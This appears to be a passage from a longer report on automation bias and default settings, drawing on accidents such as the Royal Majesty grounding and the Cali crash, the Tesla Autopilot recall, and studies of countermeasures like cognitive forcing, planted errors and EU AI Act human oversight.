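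Some developers decide which actions need approval by how much damage a mistake could do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a survey by Michael and Roesner which found that commercial agents often make users choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they can hardly inspect. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose default lies between the two. Its agents can read files and logs, and edit files in the user's own project, without asking. They must ask before changing most other files, and before submitting a job to the computing system, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

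This follows the logic of the earlier calculation, since a bad edit inside a project is usually easy to undo and a wrongly submitted job may not be. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear to be irreversible. A default that asked for approval only for those actions would produce about one prompt for every 125 actions, but it would rely on the software to recognise which ones are irreversible.

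## Accidents in which a preset value or fallback mode went unnoticed

A navigation device that loses its satellite signal may switch by default to a backup method and keep displaying a position. A permission prompt at least shows users that there is something to decide, but an operator who misses this switch has no particular reason to intervene.

### How a device can fail without appearing to

Designers have to decide what a device does when it loses an input or restarts after its power runs out. A blank screen would not mislead the operator but would give them no information, so designers often choose a preset state instead, such as an estimate based on the last good data. The screen then shows numbers in the same place and format as before, but they mean something different.

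Operators can easily miss a switch to a preset value or fallback mode if the only sign of it is a short beep or a small code on the display. They are also less likely to notice if the new values are plausible. For example, an error in a ship's displayed position is harder to notice when it grows by half a mile an hour than when the position suddenly jumps 500 miles.

Checking against a second instrument helps only if that instrument gets its data from a different source. Suppose a displayed position is wrong on one voyage in 1,000, and an independent instrument would reveal the error 99 times in 100. An officer who compares the two will miss an error on one voyage in 100,000. If the second instrument gets its data from the first, the two will always match, and the officer will miss an error on one voyage in 1,000.

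### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

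The ship had left Bermuda around noon the day before. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna worked loose and the receiver lost the satellites. The signal returned for a few minutes, then disappeared at about 1.12 p.m. for the rest of the voyage. The cruise line had configured the receiver to switch automatically to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and measured speed. This estimate did not allow for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. Judging from the final error, the ship drifted an average of about half a nautical mile an hour over 33 hours.

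The autopilot steered by the position that the receiver reported. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but engineers at STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read the flag. They assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would read the flag. As a result, the electronic map showed the ship on its planned track while the ship was moving away from that track.

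The autopilot did have an alarm for bad positions. It calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded the alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. But both calculations used the same compass and speed log. If *v* is the velocity those instruments indicated, *w* the drift they left out, and *t* the time since the signal disappeared, then for steady conditions:

- Receiver's position = start + *vt*
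- Autopilot's own position = start + *vt*
- Ship's true position = start + (*v* + *w*)*t*

The alarm compared the first two, whose difference stays at zero however large *wt* becomes. By the time the ship ran aground, *wt* was about 17 miles. The officers had several other possible warnings.

| Possible warning | Why it did not alert the officers |
|---|---|
| Chirps from the GPS receiver when it changed mode | They lasted one second in total, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console |
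| The codes "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver's screen | They were very small, and the officers testified that they had not seen them |
| A switch in the receiver for an external alarm | The installer had not connected an alarm to it |
| Hourly positions plotted by hand on a chart | The officers took them from the same GPS receiver |
| Loran-C, a navigation system using radio stations on land | The officers did not systematically compare it with the GPS |
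| Depth alarm | Its setting was 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |

The officers had to read coordinates off the GPS screen every hour, and the two codes were on that screen. They knew what the codes meant and noticed them immediately after the grounding, so this seems to be another case of people looking at a display without noticing what it showed.

The depth alarm measured the water beneath the keel. Officers normally set it to 0 in port, where it would otherwise sound continuously, and to 3 metres at sea. The 0 was therefore a harbour setting that nobody had changed, rather than a factory default. According to the NTSB, the 3-metre setting might have alerted the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

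The officers also missed signs outside the ship. At about 6.45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he was convinced from the GPS and the electronic map that he didn't need to.

The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never saw the next buoy. He told the captain that he had, and later explained that he had checked the GPS and it had shown the ship on track. Lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and later blue and white water straight ahead. He did nothing about either report. His radar was set to a range of six miles, and a 12-mile range would have shown the island.

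The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, the positions should have been about 14 miles apart at 5 p.m. The investigators found no evidence that Loran-C was faulty and concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

They thought that an alarm that automatically compared the two systems might have prevented the accident. Near Bermuda, good readings from the two could differ by up to a mile, so the alarm would need a wide margin to avoid constant false alarms. Even with a two-mile margin, it would have sounded within about six hours at the average rate of drift, more than a day before the grounding.

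The NTSB found that the probable causes were the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Switching to dead reckoning by default was reasonable, because an estimated position in mid-ocean is better than none. It became dangerous because the main console showed the estimate exactly as if it were a satellite position. The officers could still have caught the error with other checks, but most of those they made relied on the same receiver.

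### The GPS unit in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American soldiers and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. The bomb killed three Americans and five Afghans, and nearly killed Hamid Karzai, who was about to become Afghanistan's interim leader. Jelinek (2001), in *3 Americans killed, 19 wounded by 'friendly fire'*, reported the same day that the bomb had missed its target.

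A later account suggests that the bomb hit the coordinates it was given. In *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, published in The Washington Post, Loeb (2002) reported that an Air Force controller on the ground was using a handheld GPS unit to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban outpost. He changed the battery, not realising that the unit would come back on showing its own coordinates. The aircraft received those coordinates instead of the outpost's.

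StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002), a secondary account, adds that the controller had calculated the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets a few minutes earlier. He then recalculated it in decimal degrees for the Air Force before changing the battery. If this is right, he could have compared the new coordinates with the earlier set, but only after converting them. For example, 31°30′36″ and 31.51° are the same latitude, but this is not obvious at a glance.

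The unit's own coordinates would also have looked plausible. In a hypothetical example, a controller is at latitude 31.510 degrees and his target, two kilometres north, is at 31.528. A controller who had memorised his own position might recognise it, but one who had just restarted the unit under pressure could easily mistake it for the target's.

Showing the unit's own location is a sensible default for most users, who switch on a GPS receiver to find out where they are, but it is dangerous for someone choosing where to drop a bomb. Unlike the officers on the Royal Majesty, who did not know that their receiver had changed mode, the controller knew that the unit had restarted. He apparently did not know which position it would show afterwards. A label such as "own position" beside the coordinates might have told him, but the press accounts do not describe the screen in enough detail to tell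 whether it had one.

This explanation is much less certain than the one for the Royal Majesty. Loeb attributed it to one unnamed senior defence official, and Lawrence Journal-World (2002) reported later that week that the incident was still under review. Accounts also differ on where the bomb landed. In PBS's *Soldiers Killed in "Friendly Fire" Incident* (2001), a Pentagon spokesman put it about 100 metres from the anti-Taliban fighters, while Loeb wrote that it hit the command post they shared with the Americans. The battery account plausibly describes a known kind of error, but it lacks the recovered equipment, recorded data and tests that an official investigation can provide.

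### American Airlines 965

On 20 December 1995, a Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, hit a mountain at night, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. According to the official investigation by Colombia's aviation authority (Aeronautica Civil, *Cali Accident Report*, 1996), the pilots were using a flight management system, a computer that stores the route and can steer the aircraft along it.

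At 9.35 p.m., the captain misinterpreted a clearance to Cali as permission to fly there directly, and entered a direct route. The system then removed from the display every navigation point between the aircraft and Cali, including Tulua, where the approach to the airport began. Boeing had developed a software change that kept such points on the display, but this aircraft did not have it.

About a minute later, the controller offered the crew a straight-in approach to a different runway. The flight was late, and the pilots accepted after a four-second exchange. They then had to find the new chart, reprogram the computer, descend faster and keep track of their position. They crashed less than five minutes after the offer.

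The new approach led over a radio beacon called Rozo, which the chart labelled "R". One pilot entered "R" into the computer, which listed 12 beacons with that identifier, starting with the nearest. The pilot selected the first, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned east towards the mountains while still descending.

Rozo was not on the list. The Colombian government had assigned the letter R to both beacons, but the database could not accept the same identifier twice. Jeppesen, the company that supplied the database and the charts, had given the letter to Romeo because Bogotá was the larger city. To find Rozo, a pilot had to type its full name.

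Romeo was about 132 nautical miles from Tulua and Rozo about 31, based on the report's coordinates, so Rozo would have been at the top of the list if it had been included. (The report gives 132 miles as Romeo's distance from Cali, but its coordinates don't support that.) Choosing the first entry was a reasonable habit when the list included all the nearest beacons, but it failed here because the list left out the one the crew wanted.

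The pilots could have seen the mistake before the aircraft turned. When investigators entered "R" in a simulator, a dashed white line appeared on the map, pointing east-northeast off its edge. The line became solid magenta only when they confirmed the change. The airline required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before confirming, but this crew did not.

The aircraft flew east for about a minute while both pilots tried to work out where they were. The captain kept looking for Tulua, which was already behind them. When they turned back towards Rozo, there was high ground in between. The ground proximity warning sounded about 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. The crew applied full power and pulled up but did not retract the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that they had extended to descend faster. Investigators could not determine whether the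 aircraft would have cleared the mountain with the speedbrakes retracted.

Aeronautica Civil held that the crew caused the accident through a series of errors that "individually were not causal". Aviation Safety Network quotes the contributing factors as the crew's efforts to save time, the extended speedbrakes, the removal of intermediate points from the display, and the differences between names in the computer and on the charts.

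Selecting Romeo was a commission error that the list's order and its omission of Rozo made likely. It was not a default, because it required the pilots to act. The removal of Tulua was closer to a silent default, since the captain had asked only for a direct route and the system deleted the points automatically. Human checking was the last safeguard against both errors, and it failed when the pilots had the least time for it. The airline's recent training had covered a similar accident, a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, and these pilots had probably taken the course.

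### What accidents can prove

One accident is enough to prove some claims about equipment. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty could not detect drift when the receiver was using dead reckoning, because the two positions it compared came from the same instruments. Tests after the grounding confirmed that the loose cable caused the receiver to send dead-reckoning positions to the autopilot. Investigators also showed in a simulator that entering "R" would not call up Rozo.

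Claims about what the operators were thinking are less certain. The Cali investigators could not tell which pilot had selected Romeo. Both pilots died and the recording contained no explanation, so the investigators had to infer that he believed it was Rozo. The Royal Majesty's officers survived, but they had reason to defend themselves, and at least one had lied to the captain during the voyage.

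Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Two fishing boats saw the Royal Majesty in the wrong place almost two hours before the grounding, and one of them radioed the ship, giving its position. But that position was about 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was, and the message did not sound urgent. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond. However, he had seen the buoys on earlier trips, by eye and on radar, so their absence should have worried him even without hindsight.

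We cannot tell from an accident with several causes how much each one contributed. A secure cable, a connected alarm, a correctly set depth alarm or a check of Loran-C might each have prevented the Royal Majesty's grounding, so it makes no sense to say that the dead-reckoning default was responsible for, say, 30% of it. An investigator can still ask which fix would be cheap and would also prevent other accidents, but that is a judgement about future cases.

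The number of times the same default did no harm is also missing. The Royal Majesty's GPS signal had dropped out before, usually for a few minutes. The same chirps and codes occurred, but the position alarm usually sounded too, and the electronic map jumped about. The officers noticed and dealt with these episodes, so they may have learned to expect GPS trouble to be obvious and to rely on the alarm instead of the two small codes.

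Nobody counted these episodes, or those on other ships with similar equipment. Suppose that GPS receivers switch to dead reckoning 1,000 times, officers notice 990 of the switches, and one of the other ten leads to a grounding. Officers missed only 1% of the switches, but the grounding is the only case that produces an accident report. Someone who read only such reports would conclude that officers never notice the switch, because the reports leave out the cases in which they did.

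Accident reports also have no comparison group, so the grounding does not show whether navigating with an electronic map is safer than navigating by hand. Ships ran aground long before they had GPS. According to the NTSB's report, DNV, which sets standards for ships, began working on bridge design in the early 1970s because human error was causing so many groundings and collisions. An officer without an electronic map might have watched for buoys more carefully, but he might also have miscalculated the ship's position.

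Because the student flight simulation was an experiment, the researchers knew exactly how many events the aid had failed to announce, and they could compare students who had the aid with students who did not.

A similar experiment could test the NTSB's claim that a longer GPS alarm would have alerted the officers. Researchers could put ships' officers in a bridge simulator and disconnect the GPS antenna without telling them. Half of the officers, chosen at random, would hear the one-second chirps, and the other half would hear an alarm that continued until they silenced it. The researchers would record how long each officer took to discover the problem.

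The years of good service that preceded the Royal Majesty's GPS failure are hard to reproduce in an experiment. The ship had relied on its GPS for about three years, and its officers had been getting false positions for more than 30 hours before it ran aground. Short experiments with frequent errors, like the student flights, may therefore underestimate how long a silent failure can go unnoticed.

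## Changing the default and other countermeasures

The Royal Majesty's depth alarm might have warned its officers if it had automatically reset to 3 metres whenever the ship left port. A default like this works even when the operator is distracted, which is harder to achieve with training or warnings. But somebody has to choose one value for many different cases.

### A safer preset, or no preset

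The safest preset can differ from the most common value. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients need a medicine twice a day, 30 need it once, and an overdose does 10 units of harm while an underdose does 1. If nobody corrects the preset, twice daily gives 30 patients too much, for 300 units of harm, and once daily gives 70 too little, for 70 units. Once daily is safer, but careful physicians then have to correct 70 orders instead of 30.

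The opioid and platelet-count studies showed that physicians readily follow new presets. Wang and Groene (2020) reviewed 17 studies in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* and reached much the same conclusion. Because physicians follow a bad preset just as readily, a designer may prefer to leave the field empty and make the physician fill it in.

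An empty field would have forced the resident in the phenytoin case to think about the frequency, but people also make mistakes filling in fields. If a preset is wrong for a share *e* of patients, users fail to correct a share *s* of those wrong values, and users fill in empty fields incorrectly at a rate *u*, then the empty field is safer when *es* is greater than *u*. For example, if users miss half of the wrong presets and make mistakes in 1% of empty fields, the preset is safer if it is wrong for fewer than 2% of patients. This comparison ignores the time the preset saves and the occasional user who changes a correct value to a wrong one.

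The best trial of required choice, also called active choice, measured whether physicians prescribed more, rather than whether they caught errors. In *Effect of an Automated Patient Dashboard Using Active Choice and Peer Comparison*, Patel, Kurtzman and colleagues (2018) randomised 96 primary care physicians with 4,774 patients who qualified for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but had never been prescribed one. A third of the physicians carried on as usual. The others got an email that linked to a list of their patients and asked them to decide whether to prescribe a statin for each one. Half of the physicians who got the email also learned how their prescribing compared with their colleagues'.

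| Group | Opened the list | Signed orders through it | Patients prescribed a statin | Adjusted difference from usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | – | – | 2.6% | – |
| Required choice | 16 of 32 | 2 of 32 | 6.7% | 4.1 points (−0.8 to 13.1) |
| Required choice and comparison with colleagues | 12 of 32 | 8 of 32 | 8.0% | 5.8 points (0.9 to 13.5) |

The choice was not really required, since half of the physicians in the choice-only group never opened the list. At the usual-care rate, about 45 of that group's 1,743 patients would have got a statin, but 116 did. Only two physicians in the group signed orders through the system, so a couple of physicians with long lists may account for much of the increase. That would help explain why the estimate is so uncertain.

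The screen also made prescribing easier than refusing. Physicians could select the same statin for every patient with one click, but had to give a reason for each refusal. A physician could therefore meet the requirement to choose without considering any individual patient.

Prompts within the patient's record are harder to ignore. Wang and Groene describe two studies in which physicians had to accept or cancel an order during the visit. Relative to comparison practices, orders rose by 6.6 percentage points for influenza vaccination, 11.8 for colonoscopy and 12.4 for mammography. Neither study was randomised, and both took place in the same three practices. The goal was to increase orders, so the studies can't show whether physicians accepted the right ones.

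Designers can also make "no advice" the default and show a recommendation only when the operator asks for one. This protects against commission errors, because an operator who hasn't seen a wrong recommendation can't follow it. But operators who don't know they have missed something have no reason to ask. Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions in the student prescribing experiment, and much of that benefit would disappear if the students had to request the alerts.

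### Tesla's optional safeguard

When a safeguard is a setting, its default affects how many people it protects. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Autopilot combines cruise control, which manages speed, with automatic steering. A driver who accidentally nudged the wheel could cancel the steering but leave cruise control on, so the car kept moving at speed with nobody steering. As on the Royal Majesty, one function had stopped while the rest kept running.

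Part of Tesla's remedy was a "single-pull" setting. When it is on, cancelling the automatic steering also cancels cruise control, and the car slows down enough for the driver to notice. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla from the US road-safety regulator, the setting was off by default in cars that received the recall as an update. Drivers had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving.

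When a safeguard is optional, the first people to turn it on are probably those who already know about the danger. A driver who has never heard of accidental steering cancellation needs the setting more but is less likely to turn it on.

NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy in April 2024. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In five, the driver inadvertently cancelled the steering while cruise control stayed on, the problem that the single-pull setting addresses. NHTSA did not report whether the setting was on in those five cars. It asked Tesla how many cars had the setting on each week, and how far cars had travelled on Autopilot with and without the update. Without those figures, the 20 crashes can't show how well the remedy worked.

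Other parts of the remedy applied automatically, including a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings, but this did not guarantee that they worked. When NHTSA's testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure includes all cars with the update, whether or not the optional setting was turned on. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion to its investigation by October 2026.

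A separate investigation, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, moved to a more serious stage in March 2026. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the investigation covers nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor visibility. A setting like single-pull would not help there, because the system did not detect in time that the driver was needed.

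### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes operators think before they accept advice, for example by having them record their own judgement first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that the idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve a similar purpose.

Much of the later work on AI advice builds on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They tested three designs, in which people answered before seeing the recommendation, waited for it to appear, or had to click to see it. People relied on wrong advice significantly less with these designs than when the system simply explained its recommendations. The main comparison pooled the three designs, so it does not show that answering first works by itself.

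In the experiment, people also tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. This is a drawback for employers, because people who dislike such thinking may be the most likely to accept advice without checking it.

Later results are less encouraging. Judging first had no clear benefit in the heart-sound study. In the eardrum experiment, all participants judged the images before seeing the AI's advice, but they still abandoned about half of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. That experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so judging first may still have lowered the rate.

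*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (Kupfer et al., 2023) describes a personnel-selection experiment by Langer and co-workers. People who reviewed applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions, and felt more capable, than people who saw the ranking first. This might make it easier to introduce a procedure in which people review applicants first, but satisfaction is not evidence that they chose better applicants.

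A first judgement is useful mainly because it shows the operator where they disagree with the aid. Suppose a physician is right in 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the aid in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree in 260 cases, which include 80 of the aid's 100 errors. Rechecking those 260 takes much less work than rechecking all 1,000.

What the physician does next determines the result:

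| How the physician settles disagreements | Final answers correct |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the first answer | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 85% |
| Always follows the aid | 90% |
| Looks again and is right in 90% of them | 95.4% |

Judging a case before seeing the system's advice helps only if a second look can show whether the person or the system is right. In the heart-sound study, a physician could replay the recording, but a murmur that was ambiguous the first time was probably still ambiguous the second. A prescriber who disagrees with an alert can look up the medicine, so judging first should help more with prescribing.

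The procedure also can't reveal errors that the operator and the aid share. In the example, both are wrong in 20 cases, and the physician who sees the aid agree may become more confident. There will be more such cases if blurred images mislead them both. An operator who knows that advice is coming may also enter a careless first answer, and then the disagreements contain little information.

Finally, requiring a first judgement in every case makes the operator do the whole job unaided each time, which removes much of the time saving that justified buying the aid. A hospital could keep more of that saving by asking for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. It would also learn how accurate its physicians are without advice.

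### Warnings, accountability and a second person

Telling operators that the aid makes mistakes is a cheaper countermeasure. Kupfer and colleagues tested this with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants chose five for each. The researchers had planted three errors per job: the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by opening pages beyond the overview.

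One group got basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check. A third read that European data-protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instructions | Detail pages opened (job 1, job 2) | Suitable applicants chosen, out of 5 (job 1, job 2) | Own rating of decisions, out of 5 |
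|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3, 8.4 | 4.10, 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2, 14.8 | 4.39, 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Legal responsibility | 10.5, 9.9 | 4.16, 4.19 | 4.16 |

The warned group checked more on some measures, though the difference in detail pages was statistically significant only for the first job. They did not choose significantly better applicants than the group with basic instructions, but they rated their own decisions higher. A warning may therefore make people more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions.

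The task was rather easy. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, with correlations of up to 0.49. But conscientious or able participants may both check more and choose better, so the correlation doesn't show that extra checking would help everybody. The score also counted the suitable applicants participants chose, rather than the wrong ratings they followed, so it is only an indirect measure of commission errors.

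The group with legal responsibility felt more responsible than the others but did not check significantly more. This seems to contradict Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found in 2000 that people in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. According to Kupfer and colleagues, the accountable participants in that study checked the aid more and made better decisions.

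The difference may arise because participants in an experiment already expect someone to judge them, so an extra paragraph about responsibility adds little. It may also depend on the type of accountability. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests that if a hospital investigates physicians only after an override goes wrong, the risk of blame gives them a reason to follow the aid even when it is probably mistaken. Asking every physician which evidence they checked, whether or not they followed the aid, does not penalize disagreement in this way. But it takes time, and people may fill in such a record as mechanically as the logs Bainbridge described.

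Adding a second person is a more expensive safeguard. If two people each catch 60% of an aid's errors independently, together they catch 84%. But in Skitka and colleagues' 2000 experiment with 144 students, described earlier, pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Both members of a pair saw the same aid at the same time, so if it failed to flag a problem, both could miss it, and each may have expected the other to check.

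In the same experiment, explaining automation bias to students reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Kupfer and colleagues add that these students did better than others who had only been prompted to verify the aid. A general reminder to be careful may be too vague, while people who have had the bias explained to them know which mistake to expect. The explanation still does not help them notice an event the aid did not flag, because nothing on the screen prompts them to apply what they learned.

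### Practising on failures

Operators can also experience the aid's failures during training instead of only reading about them. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 participants in a simulated process-control task in which an aid diagnosed faults. Participants who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, although many still did not check everything.

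The evidence about commission errors is weaker. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least, so more checking should in principle prevent some errors. But an experiment with 24 people and very few wrong diagnoses gives a much more precise estimate of how often people check than of how often they are misled. The later life-support experiments found that some people open the contradicting readings and follow the aid anyway, and training that only increases checking would not help them.

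The effect of practising with failures may also wear off. Trainees who meet two failures in an afternoon and then see six months of correct output return to Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop, where each skipped check seems harmless. They may also learn to look only for the failure they practised. A trainee who has seen the aid misread a pressure gauge may not expect it to miss a leak.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest continuing the practice at work by deliberately programming errors into the aid and pointing them out when the operator misses them. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the organisation plants another 20 errors among those cases, the operator encounters an error about once in 48 cases. The planted errors also let the organisation estimate the operator's detection rate, which accident reports can't show. If an operator catches 12 of the 20, the estimate is 60%, although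 with so few errors the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

Planted errors are risky in live work, because if the operator misses one, the software must withdraw it before it affects a patient or an aircraft. They also show only how well people catch the kind of error that was planted. A dose of 100 times the normal amount is easy to notice, so catching it is little evidence that the operator would notice a dose of twice the normal amount.

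### Uncertainty, graded alarms and explanations

A display can help operators decide which outputs to check by marking the ones the aid is uncertain about. Suppose an aid makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 100 cases as uncertain. If 40 of the errors are among the marked cases, an operator who checks only those can find up to 80% of the errors with a tenth of the work. If the marks are unrelated to the errors, the operator will find only about five. Operators will also have less reason to check the unmarked cases, so any errors there become more dangerous.

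Graded alarms apply the same idea to signals. Aid A and the stricter Aid B in the earlier comparison were about equally good at telling problems from harmless cases, so one aid with two thresholds could behave roughly like both. In the same 20,000 cases, it would give 219 strong alarms, about 55% of them real, and 951 weak ones, about 6% real.

An operator could then respond to a strong alarm at once and look at the weak ones when time allows. But the weak alarms contain 60 real problems. If a busy operator ignores them all, the graded system catches no more than Aid B, and the organisation may wrongly believe it has Aid A's protection.

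Explanations are a more popular remedy, but they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty lowered their decision thresholds more than people who saw only a recommendation. Gaube and colleagues, citing several studies, conclude that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that people understand a system or intervene reliably.

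An explanation should help most when it makes the output quicker to verify. If an aid is wrong once in 200 cases and an error does harm equivalent to losing 500 minutes, the earlier calculation implies that each check is worth up to two and a half minutes. An explanation that shortens the check from four minutes to one therefore makes checking worthwhile.

For example, an alert could report a penicillin allergy and link to the entry in the record, so the physician can check whether it concerns this patient and this medicine. An alert that explains a "high risk" score by citing the patient's medical history sounds equally reasonable, but the physician has to read the whole history to check it. This kind of explanation may even reduce checking by making the aid seem more competent.

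Showing more detail does not necessarily improve decisions. Kupfer and colleagues gave half of their participants one overall score for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose about equally well. Participants with the single score spent less time on the overview (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job) but did not open significantly fewer of the other pages. Both groups could reach the same information with the same effort, which may be why their decisions were similar.

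### Monitoring the aid and stating the goal

Some failures are nearly impossible to notice one case at a time. Suppose an aid's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A physician who handles 50 cases a month would see about two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. A hospital that audits 500 cases would expect 20 errors instead of 10. Chance usually moves a count of 10 by about three in either direction, so 20 would be a clear warning.

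The audit has to include cases in which the aid gave no alarm, or it will not find misses. It also needs the right answer for each case, which may require a second specialist or months of follow-up. Meanwhile, the aid may continue to make the same errors.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports, the people responsible for the system might watch for declining performance and retrain it, and a compliance officer might enforce legal and contractual requirements. Someone who notices a problem they can't fix passes it to another layer. The radiologist therefore doesn't have to detect a slow decline alone, but needs an easy way to report suspicious cases and someone who will act on those reports.

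They also distinguish three goals. An operator might only need to take over when the system fails (*handover*), might also have to find and correct wrong outputs (*error detection*), or might be expected to work with the system so well that the two outperform either alone (*synergy*). An organisation should decide which it wants, because each requires a different test:

- For handover, it can measure how quickly operators take control after a failure.
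- For error detection, it can count how many wrong outputs they catch.
- For synergy, it must also count the correct outputs that they wrongly change.

A policy that "a human reviews every recommendation" does not specify what the review should achieve. An operator could comply by clicking "approve" 500 times a day, and a productivity target that rewards fast approval would encourage that.

Gaube and colleagues developed a template for recording who monitors what, when they should intervene and what authority they have. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. Their tests on four example cases show that the template can expose gaps in an oversight plan, but they don't show that it reduces errors in use.

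### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", known in the Act as automation bias.

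The EU has postponed these duties through amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The objection to the awareness requirement is that people can know about automation bias and still show it. A provider could add a paragraph about the bias to the manual, and an employer could cover it in a course. Kupfer and colleagues tested similar instructions in an experiment, but neither the warning nor the reminder of legal responsibility significantly improved people's choices. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial were still susceptible to planted errors after their AI course.

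Awareness of automation bias also doesn't give people the time, information or authority they need to correct errors. A recruiter who knows about the bias may still have no way to catch a wrong rating if they have 30 seconds per applicant and cannot see the original CV. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

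This is a good objection to relying on awareness alone, but Article 14 requires more than awareness. A system whose users can't interpret its output or can't practically override it would fail other parts of the article, however many warnings it displayed. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, the article also generally requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. This is closer to an independent second check than the setup in Skitka and colleagues' experiment, although two people who see the same misleading match could still make the same mistake.

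Much will depend on what regulators accept as evidence that people can oversee a system "effectively". If a written procedure and a training certificate are enough, a provider could comply without knowing whether anyone catches errors. Regulators could instead ask providers to test typical users with realistic workloads and report how many wrong outputs the users corrected and how many correct ones they changed. Such tests would detect a recruiter who approved everything, but they would cost more and would miss failures that nobody thought to include.
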